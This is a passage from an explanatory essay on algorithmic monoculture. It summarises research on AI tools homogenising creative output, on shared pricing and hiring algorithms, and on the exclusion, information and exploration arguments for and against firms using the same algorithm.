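Raghavan assumes that rewording the question mostly doesn't solve this. In his model, a tool ranks the possible answers from most to least likely, and users who want the same thing can change the probabilities but not the order. If the tool ranks "salmon" above "snapper", a user can make "snapper" almost as likely as "salmon", but not more likely. He gives several reasons why this could be roughly true. Developers try to make their tools answer consistently when a question is worded differently, and some systems rewrite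 users' prompts before answering them. Different tools, by contrast, learn from somewhat different data.

He tested the assumption on six language models, using 11 prompts and three settings for randomness, which gave 33 versions of each model. Some prompts asked for answers that nobody else would think of. He measured how much probability would have to move for two versions to rank answers in the same order. The rankings shifted with the prompt, but much less than they differed between models, and a standard clustering program correctly grouped all the versions by model. More elaborate prompts, or ones with personal details, might have a larger effect.

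In the game itself, each producer uses a tool to make one item. An item of type k is worth d_k to a producer who is the only one to make it. If C producers make it, each receives

d_k / C^γ

where γ sets how severely the market punishes duplication. At γ = 0 duplication costs nothing, at γ = 1 the producers split the value equally, and as γ grows without limit the game approaches the Scattergories rule, under which duplicates earn nothing.

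Raghavan works through a case with two producers, equal splitting and two products worth 3 and 2. Call them cat posters and dog posters, and suppose that both producers use a tool that ranks cats first. If they always make cat posters, they earn 1.5 each. If one producer makes a cat poster with probability p, the other can expect to earn

from a cat poster: 3(1 − p) + 1.5p = 3 − 1.5p

from a dog poster: 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p

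These are equal at p = 4/5. When both producers choose cats with probability 4/5 and dogs with probability 1/5, neither can gain by changing, and each expects to earn 1.8. Competition has made them more varied and raised the total value from 3 to 3.6.

If both producers chose cats with probability 3/5 and dogs with probability 2/5, the total would rise further, to 3.8, the most they can earn by using the same strategy. But a producer who posted cats would then earn 2.1 on average, and one who posted dogs 1.6, so each would be tempted to make more cats. Part of the extra income would come from the other producer's sales and add nothing to the total.

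A second tool that ranks dogs first would help. One producer could then always make cats and the other always dogs, for a total of 5, and neither would gain by switching. A producer with no competitors would have no use for the second tool, because dogs are worth less than cats.

Raghavan proved that the pattern holds for any number of products. Adding producers or penalizing duplication more harshly never makes the equilibrium less varied, and the socially best common strategy is always at least as varied as the equilibrium. Here, one strategy is more varied than another if, for any number k, its k top-ranked products have no larger a combined probability. In the poster example, as the number of producers grows, the equilibrium approaches 3/5 cats and 2/5 dogs, in proportion to their values, while the socially best strategy approaches half of each.

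The price of anarchy is at most 2, as in the hiring game. Raghavan derived this bound separately and constructed cases that come arbitrarily close to it.

### Testing the theory with word games and app icons

To test these predictions, Raghavan simulated Scattergories with the six language models on 25 combinations of letter and category, with up to 15 players. He used a seventh model to check whether answers were valid. Players who gave the same answer split the point. Each player could adjust only the model's temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more or less common. A higher temperature gives more varied answers but also more wrong ones, such as "sandal" for a fish.

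As the theory predicts, the equilibrium temperature rose with the number of players and never exceeded the socially best temperature. Some games had no equilibrium in which everyone chose the same temperature. Where one existed, players scored nearly as well as they would have at the socially best temperature, losing much less than the half that the bound allows.

The best model depended on the number of players. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 only 68%. With more players, Phi did better. Llama's most common answer was usually right, but the other answers it gave at higher temperatures were largely wrong, while Phi could produce many different correct ones. Raghavan suggests that Llama's more extensive training on human preferences may have narrowed its range, but he did not test this. When players could choose between the two models,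 most chose Phi in the larger games. Llama 3.2 did worse than Llama 3.1 at every level of competition, but some players still used it when they could choose either.

Raghavan ran a similar test with four image generators. Each simulated producer chose a generator and made an app icon from a written description, and the image closest to the real icon won. CogView4 came closest on average, but the other generators kept part of the market. The images became more varied as the number of producers grew, but they were still less varied than would have been best.

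The language models were small and dated from 2024, so their ranking is weak evidence of how current products would rank. The players were also simulated, and the results show what would be in their interest, not what real writers or designers do. The theory covers only markets in which people do worse when their work resembles others' work. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems, who aren't harmed by writing problems similar to other teachers' until someone posts the solutions online.

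The model also leaves out some of the value of variety, because it counts benefits to the public only when they affect producers' income. For example, AI developers benefit from the diversity of the public writing and images they collect, but the people who made those works get no reward for it. If such benefits are large, the shortage of variety is worse than the theorem implies.

Producers can move apart only if developers offer them different tools. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) studied whether competition for high rankings makes developers' models alike. In their theory, developers who are good at the same things tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths can remain distinct. In rankings and usage data, developers improved fastest where they lagged behind competitors but kept some of their particular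 strengths. The top of the rankings became more crowded, yet usage spread across more developers. These findings are compatible with the evidence on correlated errors, since a model that is stronger at coding than at writing can still make the same mistakes as its competitors.

### When firms prefer to be alike

Competition encourages variety in Raghavan's game because similarity hurts producers, but in pricing it can hurt customers instead. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Creel and colleagues, 2025), which Raghavan co-wrote, models two firms that sell the same product and use algorithms to decide which customers to offer a discount. The algorithms try to predict who would pay full price.

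Suppose each firm's algorithm classifies 70% of customers correctly. If the errors are independent, someone who can afford only the discounted price gets at least one discount 91% of the time. If both firms use the same algorithm, that falls to 70%. Someone willing to pay full price finds a discount 51% of the time with independent errors and 30% with a shared algorithm. Jo and colleagues proved that customers are always worse off when the algorithms' errors are more correlated, as long as both firms follow their algorithms' advice.

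Firms have mixed interests in using similar algorithms. A firm that charges full price wants its competitor to do the same, because a competitor's discount would take most of its sales, but a firm that offers a discount also wants its competitor to charge full price. The more readily customers switch to a cheaper offer, the more firms gain from similar algorithms, and they may even accept worse predictions to get them.

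In one case, three-quarters of customers would pay full price, and a full-price sale earns three times as much as a discounted one. When the firms' prices differ, a customer who would pay either chooses the higher one only 10% of the time. If the firms share an algorithm that is right 60% of the time, each earns 0.90 per customer, counting the profit on a discounted sale as 1. With independent algorithms that are right 70% of the time, each earns 0.89. Switching from these independent algorithms to the shared one raises the share of poorer customers who get no offer they can afford from 9% to 40%. Jo and colleagues report that firms would still prefer the shared algorithm if the independent ones were right 72% of the time, though their payoff table puts the break-even point nearer 71%.

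The researchers found the same preference in a simulation that used Californian census records and treated an income above $50,000 as a sign that someone would pay full price. Each firm could choose a more accurate type of model or a simpler type whose errors were more alike across firms. When customers were sensitive to price and full-price sales were much more profitable, each firm earned more if both used the simpler type.

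The firms would not necessarily end up there, because using the more accurate models was also an equilibrium. To leave that equilibrium without an agreement, one firm would have to switch first and lose money until the other followed. US law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but it generally allows each to choose the best model available, even if they choose the same one. Jo and colleagues suggest that courts could treat a public switch to a less accurate model as an invitation to collude, since it makes little business sense otherwise. They have not shown that any real firm has done this, and their main model has only two firms and two fixed prices.

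## Is algorithmic monoculture as harmful as its critics say?

Shared pricing algorithms can leave more customers without a discount, and critics of algorithmic monoculture expect a similar effect in hiring. In April 2026, Raghavan and Brian Hedden, a philosopher at MIT, concluded that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They reject the best-known objection, about exclusion, but take objections about lost information more seriously.

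### Shut out everywhere

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors developed the exclusion argument, which holds that if every employer screens with the same algorithm, an applicant whom it underrates has no other employer to try. Hedden and Raghavan cite the case of Kyle Behm, from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. After many rejections, Behm learned that the firms he had applied to all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

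On this view, using an accurate algorithm can still be unjust. In *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), Jain, Suriyakumar, Creel and colleagues borrow the idea of a "bottleneck" from Joseph Fishkin, a theorist of equal opportunity. A bottleneck is severe if it affects many people and opportunities and is hard to get around. Their example is a society that gives everything of value to its warriors and picks them by a single contest at age sixteen. Training all children equally would make the contest fairer, but a child with no talent for fighting would still have no route to a good life.

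In an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss, Creel also argues from contractualism, a moral theory that judges a system by whether anyone living under it could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every employer screens out could reasonably reject monoculture if a cheap, workable alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just move it to other people. She proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

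Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of people without work depends on the number of jobs. Firms that share a ranking can't all hire the person at the top, so each one takes the best candidate still available. Peng and Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), had already made this point about markets with a fixed number of openings.

Suppose two firms in turn each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job in two of the six possible rankings, the ones that put C last. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 possible pairs. The first firm hires A in two of its six rankings, and the second prefers B to C in three of its six, so C loses out this way in six pairs. In another six, the first firm hires B and the second prefers A to C. C therefore has no job in 12 of 36 cases, the same one-third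 chance as before. With separate rankings, one firm may hire C even if the other ranks C last, but C can also come second on both lists and have no job, because one firm prefers A and the other B.

This answers Creel on her own terms, at least for a single round of hiring, because randomness would only move the exclusion to other people. The reply fails if the number of winners isn't fixed. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, separate algorithms would leave fewer people out, but only because firms would hire more people in total. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to expect that. Discounts are different because a shop can offer as many as it likes. Film awards are also different because one actor can win them all, although Hedden and Raghavan expect award shows to vary their choices to keep their audiences. They think loans and college places are roughly like jobs, and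 leave medicine and criminal justice for later work.

Creel also cares about who gets past the algorithm to a human reader, and thinks everyone else had no chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan compare this to saying a team that misses the playoffs never had a chance at the championship. They accept that an interview can give someone practice or confidence, but doubt that it is worth much if it doesn't lead to a job.

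A related worry is that one biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, a shared algorithm excludes a group of ten if it ranks them all at the bottom. Ninety separate algorithms seem far less likely to all do this, but they could still exclude the group, because under polyculture people can go without a job even if no algorithm ranks them last. Monoculture is riskier if every available algorithm is extremely biased against some group. If none is, only polyculture can exclude a whole group, through an unlucky combination of rankings. Hedden and Raghavan consider neither assumption obviously more realistic.

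The critics could instead object that monoculture excludes the same people year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a decent algorithm will respond to new qualifications and recent work, and that polyculture can be just as likely to keep excluding the same people. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again, and B is left out both times. The example shows that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover, but not which system excludes the same people more often in practice.

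### Four million job applications

The month after Hedden and Raghavan's paper, Creel and her colleagues published *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026), which bears on the dispute but does not respond to that paper. They obtained records from pymetrics, one of the vendors in Raghavan's 2019 study, on about 3.4 million people who applied to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and a pymetrics algorithm then recommended them for the position or didn't. Some positions shared an algorithm, and 42 of the algorithms served more than one company.

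Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with 4% of those who applied to ten. Both figures are higher than they would be if the decisions were unrelated. The researchers also simulated people applying more widely, to jobs linked through shared applicants to the ones they had chosen. It took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been unrelated. The least successful person in the simulation passed 52 of the 495 algorithms.

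For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which other researchers had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. They found that total rejections were about as common as chance would predict, and suggest that the excess at pymetrics may come from having a single vendor. But the fictitious applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, while real ones differ in ability, and a weak applicant will fail repeatedly even if employers judge independently. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure applicants' quality. They also could not see whom employers finally hired, so the study can't show whether anyone stayed out of work because of the shared vendor. Sarah Bana, a co-author, told Matty Smith in *Q&A* (2026) that the paper contains no causal evidence.

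The records are also relevant to Hedden and Raghavan's suggestion that monoculture makes discrimination easier to detect. Pymetrics' recommendations passed the four-fifths test when all positions were combined. But in about 11% of the positions with enough data, they failed it, with a statistically significant disparity against Black applicants. Having so many employers' records in one place made this check possible, but pymetrics' own published figures had combined the positions and so didn't show the problem. Outsiders found it only because pymetrics chose to share its data.

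Other researchers still treat exclusion as a harm of sharing models. In November 2026, Cohen and colleagues cited the 2022 work on outcome homogenization to support the view that shared models make such homogenization worse.

### Effort and gaming

A shared test might also change how people prepare for it. In conversation, Hedden and Raghavan had heard the worry that applicants could do too little to improve their results, and the opposite worry that they could do too much by gaming the test, raising their scores without getting better at the job.

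The second worry draws on a model from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). In the model, people divide their effort among activities. An evaluator wants to encourage some of these, such as learning, but can't see the effort and rewards people for measurable results. If people could get better measured results by moving effort from learning to something else, no scoring rule based on those results would make them learn.

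For example, suppose an hour of coaching adds 3 points to one test and nothing to any other, while an hour of real learning adds 2 points to every test. If there is only one test, coaching is the better use of an hour, however the evaluator rewards the score. If the evaluator averages two different tests, an hour of coaching adds 1.5 points to the average and an hour of learning adds 2, so learning is better. In general, learning is better once the number of tests exceeds the gain from coaching on one test divided by the gain from learning on each test.

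This seems to favour polyculture, but only if the tests count together. If two firms use different tests, an applicant who needs only one job may do best to pick one firm and get coached for its test. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a monoculture could combine both tests into one score and remove that incentive. The model also assumes that people know how the evaluator will score them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this line of work to pass-or-fail decisions and to people who only partly understand the rule.

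Hedden and Raghavan say the objection that monoculture gives people too little control applies only to a caricature of it, in which people can't change what the algorithm measures. They also note that the extra control people have under polyculture may be unfair. In Peng and Garg's model, sending more applications helps much more when firms judge applicants separately, which favours people who can afford to apply widely. In US college admissions in 2021–22, students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

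The caricature is closer to real practice than this reply suggests. According to Bommasani and colleagues, pymetrics stored each applicant's game results and reused them for any application within the next 330 days. An applicant who had played badly could not retake the games during that time, even when applying to a different company.

### What many firms know together

The 2021 hiring theorem had only two firms, and its losses were small. Peng and Garg found a much larger effect with many firms. In their model, each firm sees a score equal to an applicant's true value plus random noise. Firms make offers to everyone who scores above a cut-off, and applicants take the offer they like best. The cut-off settles at the level that exactly fills the jobs. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same score for an applicant, while under polyculture the noise is drawn separately for each firm, so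 an applicant gets a job if their highest score is above the cut-off.

When there are many firms and the noise is light-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are very rare, choosing applicants by their highest score selects almost exactly the best ones. Nearly everyone's highest score contains about the same amount of luck, and the cut-off rises to cancel it out. Adding firms doesn't improve a shared score. With separate scores and light-tailed noise, however, Peng and Garg proved that as the number of firms grows, the chance of a job approaches 1 for everyone good enough to deserve one of the places and 0 for everyone else.

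A numerical example, not in their paper but calculated from its formulas, shows the size of the difference. Applicants' values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in their scores follows one with a standard deviation of 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. With a shared score, someone half a standard deviation above average fails to get a job 16% of the time. With 25 firms that judge independently, this falls to about 1%. Someone equally far below average gets a job 16% of the time with a shared score and about 4% of the time with independent scores.

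This partly supports the exclusion objection. Monoculture doesn't leave more people without jobs, but more of those left out should have been hired. Successful applicants do better, though, because anyone who passes the shared test gets an offer from every firm and can choose their favourite. Under polyculture, many have to settle for a firm they like less.

The result depends on how common extreme errors are. Peng and Garg later showed that if they are common enough, a single one can outweigh any amount of merit, and polyculture with very many firms becomes a lottery in which everyone has the same chance.

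Hedden and Raghavan accept that polyculture can use more information, but give three reasons why this advantage may be smaller in practice. The first is that real evaluators make correlated errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with foreign accents, and algorithms learn from overlapping data. In the numerical case above, if any two firms' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging even an unlimited number of scores would reduce the noise only from 0.5 to about 0.35.

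They also argue that firms can look for information that the shared algorithm lacks, and will if it helps them find good people their competitors have overlooked. The bound on the price of anarchy supports this. But a firm that does its own research is no longer relying entirely on the shared algorithm. The argument gives a reason to expect that a bad monoculture won't last, but it doesn't show that the monoculture does little harm in the meantime.

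Hedden and Raghavan's most original reply is that a monoculture can pool what separate firms know. In an ensemble monoculture, firms share one algorithm that combines the estimates of many separate ones. To test this idea, they simulated a market of 1,000 candidates with the same bell curves as in the example above. In one version, firms took turns hiring one person each. In the other, each firm had ten jobs, and a standard matching procedure assigned candidates to firms. They compared the average quality of the people hired when firms used a single shared estimate, a separate estimate for each firm, or a shared average of all the separate estimates.

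The ensemble did best for every number of firms, with polyculture close behind and ordinary monoculture somewhat further back. The ensemble beat polyculture because it used all the estimates in every decision, while each firm in a polyculture used only its own. Averaging 25 independent estimates cuts the noise from 0.5 to 0.1, but someone still has to pay for all 25.

### Giving unproven candidates a chance

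Hedden and Raghavan call another objection "perhaps the most compelling", although they found it hardly developed in earlier work. The objection is that a shared algorithm may stop trying candidates or products that made a poor start. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile on LinkedIn, for example, the site may show it less often and never collect evidence that the person was good.

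They study this with a bandit problem. People arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each with an unknown chance of success. They see results only for options that someone has already tried. Each person picks the option with the better record so far, because nobody wants to accept a worse option to gather information for people who arrive later.

Suppose one option succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%, but in five early trials of each, the better option succeeds once and the worse one three times. Everyone then picks the worse option. Its record drifts towards 50%, still well above the 20% recorded for the better option, so nobody is likely to try the better one again.

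Everyone sees one shared record under monoculture, whereas under polyculture people belong to separate groups that start with the same early results but afterwards see only their own group's. If one group has a 20% chance of getting stuck on the worse option, the chance that three independent groups all do is 0.8%. If the groups settle on different options, both options build up long records, and an observer who combines the groups' results can tell which is better. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, such an observer is more likely to be wrong about which is better under monoculture. In their simulations of 1,000 choices, adding groups also reduced the failures.

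The theorem concerns what society could learn, and some groups may stay stuck on the worse option forever unless someone combines the records and tells them. Real platforms also experiment deliberately. Google and Netflix sometimes show results they expect to be slightly worse, to find out whether they are. Algorithms can do this systematically by favouring options that little is known about. Hedden and Raghavan cite research on one large company's hiring data in which such an algorithm chose a more diverse set of candidates than algorithms that picked those with the highest estimated quality. Even without deliberate experiments, differences in people's tastes can produce enough variety.

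Hiring forces some exploration too, because two firms can't employ the same person. To see whether this removes the problem, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds. Each round, the firms took turns hiring the best remaining candidate by their own estimates, and then everyone saw how all the hires had performed. Whatever the number of firms, polyculture still lost less total performance than ordinary monoculture, measured against always hiring the best people, and it left an outside observer with a more accurate idea of who the best were. Ensemble monoculture lost much less performance than either, and the observer's idea was about as accurate as under polyculture.

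The polyculture, however, started with more information than the ordinary monoculture. Each firm in the polyculture began with its own five observations of every candidate, so ten firms had 50 observations per candidate between them. Under ordinary monoculture, all the firms shared the same five. Some of the polyculture's advantage may therefore come from having more data rather than from keeping the data separate.

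### From the models to the job market

Hedden and Raghavan mostly assume that algorithms make the entire hiring decision. They chose this extreme case because, if complete agreement between firms does little harm, partial agreement probably does less. But their models also assume that every firm considers every candidate, so anyone whom one firm passes over is still available to the next. Real applicants apply to a limited number of jobs, at different times, and some posts stay empty when firms pursue the same people. Two systems that fill the same number of jobs can also differ in how long particular people search for work. Bommasani and colleagues point to research in which long unemployment itself made later interviews less likely, so an early run of rejections by one vendor's algorithm could have lasting effects.

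Ensembles also have practical problems. If one firm's algorithm uses a personality test and another's uses social media, a vendor might not find it worthwhile to combine them. If the judgments come from human managers, the vendor would have to ask every manager about every candidate, which Hedden and Raghavan admit might defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

Adding randomness is cheaper, and both sides accept that it could help. Jain and colleagues value a variety of algorithms only as a way to give different people opportunities, and accept that a single algorithm could do this if it made some choices at random. Hedden and Raghavan suggest that randomness could give a monoculture some of the benefits of polyculture. In Smith's interview, Bana advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the algorithm and see how they do. This would give some people another chance and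 supply the evidence about rejected applicants' ability that her study lacked.
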